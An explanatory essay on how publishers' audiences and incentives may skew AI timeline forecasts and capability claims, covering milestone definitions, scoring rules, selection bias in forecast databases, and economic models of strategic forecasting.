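# How audience incentives shape published AI timelines and capability claims

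## What timeline forecasts and capability claims are, and who they are for

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can already do. Company founders, research laboratories, forecasting groups, academics and commentators publish both. Investors use them to price companies, officials to draft rules, and researchers to judge which problems will still matter by the time they are solved.

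Most publishers depend on those readers for money, votes or reputation, so what they publish may lean towards what readers reward. The usual concern is hype, such as a founder promising a breakthrough before the next funding round, but the pressure can also keep people quiet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of research on general AI, recalling that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about thinking machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, warn that companies may withhold figures on how much of their research AI now does, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. The recent record does not look like simple hype either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared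 18 months of forecasts with events and judged that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, except company leaders, whose forecasts were slightly early.

### Milestones and how to settle them

A timeline estimates the date of a milestone. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work. The exact threshold matters because sources set it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets it in its charter at most economically valuable work, while some surveys ask about AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. "Top-expert-dominating AI" must meet a much higher bar, beating the best human specialists at virtually everything. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and arrives only when the economy or society changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

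Sarma and colleagues, who collect these definitions, also show how much a forecast date depends on the milestone chosen. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap reflects the time firms need to adopt a technology before it replaces anyone, but adoption probably doesn't explain all 69 years. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from the point at which it measurably changes society. So a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

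Loose wording lets a publisher make a forecast that is hard to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a German newspaper in 2025 that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). "Very surprised" might mean a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-hundred chance that such models don't arrive, and the description comes with no test for whether a model meets it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that specialises in AI timelines, gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That forecast has a milestone, a probability, a deadline and a condition, so a reader can check it against events in January 2028.

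Forecasters use "resolution" to mean settling, by criteria fixed beforehand, whether a forecast came true. A clear definition does not guarantee that a forecast can be resolved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but nobody outside the company can observe that preference. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities and are scored on them, instead write criteria that outsiders can check. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria narrow what is being forecast, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

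Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied parts of their agreement to AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could declare AGI, but because money depended on the answer, the companies required an independent panel of experts to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, and could have cut short Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates, 2030 and 2032.

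### Median dates and modal dates

Forecasters who take uncertainty seriously give probabilities over many dates, and there are two common ways to summarize these as a single date. The modal date is the most likely one. The median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented forecast.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
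|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 18% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 6% | 53% |
| 2032 | 5% | 58% |
| 2033–2040 | 22% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely year for the milestone is 2028, but they give a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. Their median is 2031, later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail. The milestone could arrive much later than 2028 but only a little earlier. The distribution has no mean, because some of the probability is on "never". A journalist could report either 2028 or 2031 and be quoting the forecaster accurately.

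A forecaster's most likely year, the mode, can differ from their median. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, kept 2027 in its title because that was still the lead author's modal year, although his median had moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median.

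### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty should occur. AGI is a single event that has not yet been settled, so forecasts of it have no track record to check. Good calibration on short-term questions, such as next year's test scores, may not carry over to AGI.

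A scoring rule turns forecasts and outcomes into a number. The most widely used is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster in the table above has to give the probability that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028. They believe it is 30%, but they can report that number or a higher or lower one.

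| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, given a true belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by the forecaster's true belief, which gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for the honest report. In general, with belief *p* and report *r*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

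Some sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest reports. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 30% would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Lower scores are better, so this rule would reward the forecaster for reporting 0%.

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares mainly about the score. The exaggerator who said 60% has the worst expected result in the table, but in three cases out of ten the event happens and their score of 0.16 beats the honest forecaster's 0.49. Readers who remember only the hits will then overrate the exaggerator. Timing can also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports inflated forecasts on Metaculus where an event could occur early and so reward forecasters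 early. In real-money markets, participants with a stake in AI companies may want to move the price itself, and Sarma and colleagues think thinly traded long-range questions are especially vulnerable to this.

### What a capability claim has to specify

Claims about the present are in one way easier to check than forecasts, because the system already exists, but the same system can produce very different scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. Both figures are correct, so someone selling the model and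 someone doubting it could each cite the one that suits them without lying.

A capability claim also depends on which system produced the result. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had helped to formalise it, so the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build but not of what Astra can do alone. The claim also needs to state the required success rate. The evaluator METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was for a 50% success rate, and repeating the five hours without the 50% makes a much bigger claim.

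### Publishers and their audiences

Most of what follows in the table is a matter of motive, and having a motive does not show that anyone acted on it.

| Publisher | Main audiences | What they can give | Why sound early or bold | Why sound late or modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Investors, customers, recruits | Capital, sales, staff | A near breakthrough justifies heavy spending | A missed date costs trust |
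| Laboratories | Customers, officials, rival laboratories | Contracts, lenient rules, standing | Strong results sell products | Strong results can bring regulation and alarm |
| Forecasting groups | Officials, donors, other forecasters | Influence, donations, reputation | Urgent findings get a hearing | A cautious date looks respectable, and is less embarrassing if wrong |
| Academics | Peers, funders, the press | Standing, grants, attention | An exciting field draws money | Colleagues may punish overclaiming |
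| Commentators | Readers, editors | Subscriptions, invitations | Alarm and wonder are interesting | Debunking has loyal readers too |

Elected officials mostly repeat other people's forecasts, but they work for votes, and voters can reward alarm about AI or reassurance.

One publisher often has several roles. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was both a commentator on AI and a supplier to it when he wrote in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Huxiu points out that he put the sentence between a count of the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and the number of further chips about to come online. A few days before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

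The people who check such claims also have audiences. Musser's article includes an appeal for subscriptions in the middle of its discussion of AGI. A November 2026 post by the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research and also calls for a pause in frontier development. RAND's review was funded partly by philanthropic gifts, though RAND says donors have no influence over findings. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review's prose, which the human researchers then checked. None of this makes the work wrong, but it does mean that one can ask who benefits from anyone's claims, so the question settles little on its own.

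### Three explanations of a skewed record

If published dates are earlier or later than a fair reading of the evidence would support, this could have happened in at least three ways, and only one involves anyone saying what they do not believe.

A selection effect may skew published AI forecasts even if everyone speaks sincerely, because the statements we see are not a fair sample of what people think. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from a group that studies AI forecasting, argues that people tend to state beliefs they think others lack, which favours both very short and very long dates. Record keepers can also be selective. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scoreboard, logs "the loudest" predictions about AI, so its August 2026 count of one success among five settled predictions applies only to loud ones. People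 who keep quiet about awkward views also contribute to the selection effect, since what does get published is still sincere.

A published timeline may reflect sincere bias, where people come to believe what suits them or what their friends believe. It may also reflect strategic reporting, where a person publishes one date and privately believes another.

The obvious test is to compare public statements with anonymous surveys, where people gain little by posturing and most respond whatever their view. AI Impacts did this and found that volunteered statements gave earlier medians, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. It attributed the gap to publication bias and knew of no other reason for the two to differ, but strategic reporting would produce the same gap. Comparing the same person's public and private answers would help separate these explanations. If the answers agree, the person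 is not posturing, which leaves selection or sincere bias. Even a perfect survey would miss one kind of selection, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field.

When forecasters' private answers are missing, their private conduct can help show what they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need "the money" within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. That plan fits his stated median at the time, which was 2027. It is decent evidence of sincerity, though a little weaker because he announced it. Company spending is harder to interpret, and huge investments may not show that executives believe their own dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that the biggest spenders are often the boldest forecasters, and that a firm may spend simply because it fears falling behind.

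Another approach is to look at what people claim after the reward changes. Until April 2026, a confirmed finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI money. Brockman made his remark in September, when that was no longer true, so the old contract cannot explain it. A wish to sell the new model or honest admiration for it could.

Sincere bias is the hardest of the three to identify because the biased person believes what they say. The sign of it is a belief that shifts with a person's interests or the people around them when the evidence hasn't changed. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives an example in the project's history of its forecasts. His median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have biased him, or they may have known something he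 didn't, and only resolved forecasts can show which. Correcting for this bias can also cause errors. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were "selected for" them, and his median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests of AI, and he moved his median to 2050.

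## Which forecasts get published and which stay private

Most collections of AI timelines list statements that people volunteered in books, articles and interviews. In 2015 AI Impacts gave five reasons to expect such lists to contain too many early dates.

People tend to state surprising beliefs, but this favours very late dates as well as very early ones, so it cannot by itself make published forecasts lean early. Worry about the near future can, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while someone who expects it in a hundred years may never mention it.

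Compilers also distort the record. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a person in conversation. A database that AI Impacts later corrected listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and left out Kapor's opposing prediction. The same database included a group who had apparently been choosing between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. The compilers entered the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and ignored the others, so the figure reflected the question's wording more than anyone's opinion. More recently, *2025 in AI predictions* at first attached the year 2035 to a forecast by Forethought, a research group, that a century of progress would fit into a decade. Forethought meant the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, and the compiler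 removed the date after a reader objected.

Careful compiling can't correct for forecasts that AI won't arrive by some date if nobody writes them down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it as part of describing that year. The other five probably won't think to mention its absence. The median of all ten beliefs is 2050, but the median of the five published ones is about 2025, so a compiler who recorded every published date correctly would still be 25 years too early. If the books had been about 2080, eight of the ten would have mentioned AI, and the published median would have been about 2040.

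The way a forecast is recorded can also make its date later than the forecaster intended. Someone who expects AI by 2020 and answers yes when asked whether it will exist in 2060 may be listed under 2060.

### A database and its misread column

The database with the Kapor bet came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute. Its researchers searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

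Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that predicting a date about 20 years off is safe, because the predictor gets credit for working on something that will matter soon and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. The publication filter could produce part of the pattern even if nobody chose dates for safety, since a person who expects AI in 80 years has little reason to write about it. But it doesn't explain why dates under 15 years away were less common.

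Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

The 2012 paper's best-known result was that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, and both Armstrong and Kaj Sotala accepted the explanation. The public database had no column recording who was an expert, but it had one for the method behind each prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last of these seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. Sixty-two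 predictions had that label, the same number that the paper had counted as expert.

An AI researcher who gave reasons was therefore classed as a non-expert, and an outsider who relied on experts was classed as an expert. Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, another general AI researcher, were both put among the non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups, which would make the groups look alike whatever experts believed. These repeat entries made up only a little over a tenth of the data, and Grace found only about ten people or entries that were obviously in the wrong group. The error therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts are the same, but it doesn't show that they differ.

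Grace had no time to redo the analysis with a proper expert column. Armstrong instead sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, using the four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up.

| Group | Put AI 10–25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

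AGI researchers and futurists make similar forecasts, while people outside all three fields are by far the most likely to predict that AI is far away. Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years off, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, in which case the 54% would represent seven AGI researchers and the 13% one person.

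### A few years or a few decades

For AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers cut 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's forecast, and entries gathered in a biased way. They then compared the remaining predictions with surveys of similar people in seven cases. These comparisons are the basis for the estimate that volunteered forecasts are less than a decade earlier than surveyed ones.

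| People surveyed | Median of similar people's public statements | Median in the survey | Survey later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (interviews) | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| AGI researchers (interviews) | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
| Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
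| AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within the range |
| Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

This evidence is weak support for any number. Three of the surveys mixed two kinds of people, so their medians only had to fall within a range up to 32 years wide. The interviews counted both as surveys and as public statements. The largest gap, 23 years, is for the "others", and the database has only six of them since 2000. AI Impacts elsewhere gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101, which would put the survey 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later. AI Impacts calls the comparison rough and did not try to control for most differences between the groups. It describes the gap as both "roughly a decade" and less than a decade, but the comparison is too imprecise for that difference to matter much. The seven rows would persuade few people if there weren't other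 good reasons to expect volunteered dates to be early.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a much larger estimate, putting the bias among AI experts at "decades". People who are hopeful about AI for reasons unrelated to expertise are more likely to enter the field, and the most hopeful of those go into AGI. The people who stay out become slightly too pessimistic as a group, but there are so many of them that losing a few optimists barely changes their average, so most of the error is among the experts.

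The two figures are consistent because they measure different effects. Comparing statements with surveys shows the effect of people choosing whether to speak. A researcher who is optimistic by temperament will be just as optimistic on an anonymous questionnaire, so the effect of who joins the field cancels out of that comparison. That effect is still present in the surveys, and about 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers. A published date could therefore be a few years early because of who spoke up and decades early because of who was in the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but response rates don't account for people who never became researchers.

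The estimate that bias amounts to decades is even less secure than the estimate of less than a decade. It comes from the gaps between groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at 18 years between AGI researchers (a median of 2033) and other AI researchers (2051), and at a further 50 years between other AI researchers and people outside the field (2101). AI Impacts treats these gaps as a probable upper limit on the bias, but concedes that it cannot rule out that experts simply know more. Later evidence has favored that explanation. Todd's comparison of recent forecasts with events found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, and in late 2026 the AGI researchers' 2033 looks much more plausible than the outsiders' 2101. Adding several decades to the experts' dates would probably have made them less accurate.

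### Silence about short timelines

Some people who expected AGI soon kept quiet because they thought talking about it would speed it up. A persuasive case that AGI is near could draw in money and researchers, and the reasons behind it might point them to the right method. Lists of published forecasts are therefore probably missing some early dates as well as late ones.

MIRI held back its research while saying openly that its timelines had shortened. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI could come sooner than they had believed, citing among other things AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. Staff as a group put a "medium-to-high" probability on there being no AGI by 2035, but on average they thought AGI before then was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI planned to keep its new lines of research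 private until at least late 2017, partly to reduce the risk of speeding up AGI and leaving less time for safety work, and partly so that researchers would not have to weigh the dangers of each result. Its *2017 in review* (2018) describes a growing policy, since early 2017, of not disclosing many of its results.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gives a more personal account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalls being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about the question would make AI come sooner. She also recalls someone at a conference in early 2017 remarking on a "short timelines bug" going around, after a prominent researcher had been telling people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away. Taylor did not believe AGI was coming soon, and she says people tried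 hard to change her mind. Her post would probably have given a later date than her colleagues expected, so a norm meant to keep short timelines from spreading may also have kept a longer estimate from being published.

Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy at the time, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but that he felt she had misunderstood him in several of her specific claims. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, not the blog post. The account of the blog post episode rests only on Taylor's memory, four years after the event.

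The worry that publishing a forecast could speed up AGI development is more plausible for the forecast's reasoning than for its dates. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI had already made AGI their stated goal, so another blog post predicting its arrival date would probably have changed little. An argument that a particular method would lead to AGI might have mattered more. MIRI could therefore have published a full probability distribution while keeping its technical reasons private, which would at least have given others a forecast to score.

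MIRI relied largely on donations, and a short timeline makes giving to a safety group seem urgent, so a critic can suspect that its undisclosed evidence is weak or absent. But an honest researcher who had found something dangerous would also disclose little, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone which is true. They can judge only the evidence that became public, such as the observation about AlphaGo.

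Other people avoid dates for reasons unrelated to a race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued at length against one method of dating AGI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) but would not give a year of his own. He thought that naming years was bad for clear thinking, that any probabilities he wrote down might be worse than his intuitions, and that dwelling on AGI dates could harm people's mental health. *Timelines to transformative AI*, a collection of individual forecasts, started from a list of well-known names and found no recent published prediction for many of them. A reader of the collection pointed out that people worried about AI risk are far more likely than sceptics to give a number.

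No one has measured how many short timelines went unpublished. An anonymous survey would let people give short timelines without starting an AI race, but the small circle around MIRI would barely change a median taken over thousands of researchers.

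## Why forecasters gain by predicting early or extreme dates

People who publish a date may have reasons to choose one they don't quite believe. A prediction that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 can come true in 2027, but nobody can prove it wrong before 2031. A forecaster who wants credit soon therefore has a reason to predict an early date, and one who wants credit that few others share has a reason to pick an unusual date, early or late. Economists have written simple models of both incentives and compared the models with forecasts of political events, inflation and economic growth.

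### Impatient forecasters

In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Yannick Hoga and Niklas Lehmann start with a best-of-three series that Alice leads 1–0. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the series and collects a reward as soon as it ends, with a larger reward for a lower Brier score. Alice can win the series in the second or third game, but Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore gives a quick win for Alice more weight than its probability justifies.

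Let *p* be the true probability that Alice wins and *q* the probability that she wins early, in the second game. Let *r* be the forecaster's discount rate, so that a reward after the second game is worth 1 + *r* times the same reward after the third. A forecaster who reports *G* has an expected loss of

*q*(1 + *r*)(1 − *G*)² + (*p* − *q*)(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *p*)*G*²

which simplifies to (*p* + *qr*)(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *p*)*G*². Setting the derivative to zero gives the report with the smallest loss:

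*G* = (*p* + *qr*) / (1 + *qr*)

Impatience has the same effect as adding *qr* to the probability of the outcome that can come early, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the best report is 0.40/1.10, or about 36%, although the forecaster believes 30%. If the forecaster is patient (*r* = 0) or the event can't happen early (*q* = 0), the best report is the forecaster's true belief, *p*.

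The direction of the error depends on the question. A forecaster asked for Bob's chances should understate them, since Bob can lose early but can't win early. Similarly, forecasts will tend to be too high for "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" and too low for "Will 2030 end without AGI?" Some questions can resolve early in either direction, such as whether a particular manager will become the next chief executive, and the theory doesn't predict which way people will lean on those.

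Hoga and Lehmann also solve the case in which the forecaster gives probabilities over many dates. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible deadline, and the forecaster is again paid when the event happens. The best report multiplies the believed chance of each date by what a reward on that date is worth today, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose someone is certain a milestone will arrive within 20 years and considers every moment in that period equally likely. Their best reported chance of arrival within *t* years is (1 − e^(−*rt*)) / (1 − e^(−20*r*)), where *r* is now an annual rate.

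| Annual discount rate | Reported chance within 5 years | Reported chance within 10 years | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest report) | 25% | 50% | 10 years |
| 5% | 35% | 62% | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 46% | 73% | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 64% | 88% | 3.4 years |

Even a modest discount rate of 5% makes the reported median more than two years earlier. A forecaster who cared almost only about the near future would report the earliest date they thought possible.

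### The test on Metaculus

Metaculus awards reputation points as soon as a question resolves, so it is a good place to look for this effect. Hoga and Lehmann sorted its yes-or-no questions by hand and found 775 that resolve on a fixed date, such as which party will control the US Senate after an election, and 798 that could resolve as "yes" early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before his term ended. Impatience should distort forecasts only in the second group.

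Hoga and Lehmann then compared 202 active forecasters' answers to fixed-date questions with their answers to questions that could resolve early. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated on fixed-date questions. On questions that could resolve early, events that happened 70% of the time received forecasts of about 79%, and events that happened 30% of the time received about 36%. The gap hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics, compared each forecaster only with themselves, or kept just one forecast per person per question.

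Impatience alone probably can't account for a gap this large. Under the two-step formula, which also holds for the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who believes 70% will report 79% only if *qr* is about 0.43. Since *q* can't exceed 0.7, *r* must be at least 0.6. The forecaster would have to value points now at 1.6 times the same points at the question's close, even though the median forecast in the data had a horizon of only 118 days. The formula also implies that the distortion should shrink as an event becomes nearly certain, but the fitted gap keeps widening. At a 90% event frequency, the fitted forecast is just over 100%, which is impossible.

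Some of the gap may come from a sincere tendency to overrate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Hoga and Lehmann accept that they can't separate such a bias from impatience, but they doubt it explains their result. On 197 questions that could only resolve as "no" early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, forecasts tended to be too low, as their theory predicts, and they think a cognitive bias would not switch direction with the question. That doesn't seem right to me as a general rule for anyone's beliefs: 

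someone who sincerely overrates the chance of change will also underrate the chance that nothing changes. Most of those 197 questions were about sports competitions as well, so they are a thin basis for ruling a bias out.

The direction of the effect applies to AI dates more reliably than its size does. AI questions made up only 2–3% of the predictions, and most long-range questions were missing because they had not yet resolved. Hoga and Lehmann expect more distortion on longer-range questions, since a longer wait gives impatience more influence. They also think their data understate how much purely self-interested forecasters would distort their predictions, because people like to be honest and may not know how the scoring works. An anonymous survey awards no points when AGI arrives, so impatience shouldn't affect its results. The earlier AGI dates on Metaculus fit the theory, but the platform's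 narrower criteria could explain them equally well.

### Counting only the questions that have resolved

Scorekeepers can introduce error even when every forecaster is honest. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that a record of resolved questions includes events that happened before their deadlines but omits events that are still pending. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. In real Metaculus data, only 35 of 2,018 questions had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for the same forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

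Many forecasting questions about AI have deadlines in the 2030s and 2040s. If a milestone with a 2040 deadline arrives in 2026, it enters the record at once, while milestones that haven't arrived stay out of it until 2040. A tally made in 2026 would therefore make even well-calibrated forecasters seem to have predicted milestones too late. Counting each question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer came years earlier, removes this bias. A forecaster who publishes a probability for each year also avoids the problem, because anyone can check the probability they gave for the end of 2026.

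### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways of dealing with impatience, and find a drawback in each.

An organiser could raise the reward over time to match the forecasters' discounting, but this requires knowing each person's discount rate and makes the scoring hard to follow. An organiser could also offer no rewards, but then forecasters would have less reason to take care, and they would still get informal rewards through their reputation. A third party could correct published forecasts afterwards, but only if they knew exactly how people misreport.

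Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask about a fixed date, such as "Will AGI exist on 1 January 2031?", and to score forecasters only when that date arrives. Any reward then comes on the same day whatever the answer, so impatience no longer favours one outcome. The organiser still has to choose a date near enough for forecasters to care about and far enough away to be useful. A few fixed dates also give less information than a full distribution, although adding dates narrows the difference. The most serious drawback for AI is that no organiser controls informal credit. If a commentator's early date comes true, people will praise them that day, and many of the best-known AI dates appear in essays and interviews that nobody formally scores.

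### Standing out and fitting in

Forecasters competing for attention gain by choosing dates that few others have chosen, whether early or late. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and beliefs, and whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that goes to whoever turns out to be right.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030, 30% in 2035 and 20% in 2040, and that those who name the right year share a prize. If all of them say 2030, each has a 50% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize. Anyone who switches to 2040 has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth 40 times as much. People will keep switching until 50 of them say 2030, 30 say 2035 and 20 say 2040, when nobody gains by switching. Readers would see three different forecasts, although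 all 100 forecasters hold the same opinion. If employers also pay for accuracy, the forecasts bunch more closely around the average.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on forecasts of US economic growth that the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37. The consensus was more accurate over the whole period than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, so standing out usually reduced accuracy. The pattern fits strategic behaviour, but it also fits overconfidence, since confident people may be more likely to work independently. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the consensus.

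No forecaster has yet earned credit for correctly naming the year of AGI, so another idea that Laster and colleagues mention may suit AI better. Their "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desktop card file, is that journalists who want a range of views keep calling the same permanent optimist or pessimist, whether or not that person has ever been right.

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who each have some private evidence and who either compete in a contest or care about their reputation. If the field's shared expectation for AGI is 2040 and a forecaster's own, equally reliable evidence points to 2030, the forecaster's honest estimate is 2035. In a contest with many rivals, the others cluster around 2040, so predicting a date slightly before 2035 barely lowers the forecaster's chance of being right and means sharing the prize with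 fewer people.

A forecaster who wants a reputation for being well informed does the opposite. Suppose a forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2030, their honest forecast is 2035, and the audience takes forecasts at face value. If they publish 2035, the audience will infer that their evidence pointed to 2030 and later judge them by how close that evidence was to the truth. Because the forecaster expects the truth to be around 2035, they want the audience to think their evidence pointed there. They therefore publish the date an honest person with evidence of 2035 would publish, which is between 2037 and 2038.

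In the table, *t* is the reliability of the forecaster's own evidence and *n* is the reliability of the shared expectation. Statisticians call this reliability "precision."

| Aim | Weight on own evidence | Weight when *t* = *n* | Published date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | *t*/(*t* + *n*) | 0.50 | 2035 |
| Winning a contest | (√(*t*² + 4*nt*) − *t*)/2*n* | 0.62 | about 2034 |
| Reputation, with a trusting audience | (*t*/(*t* + *n*))² | 0.25 | 2037–2038 |

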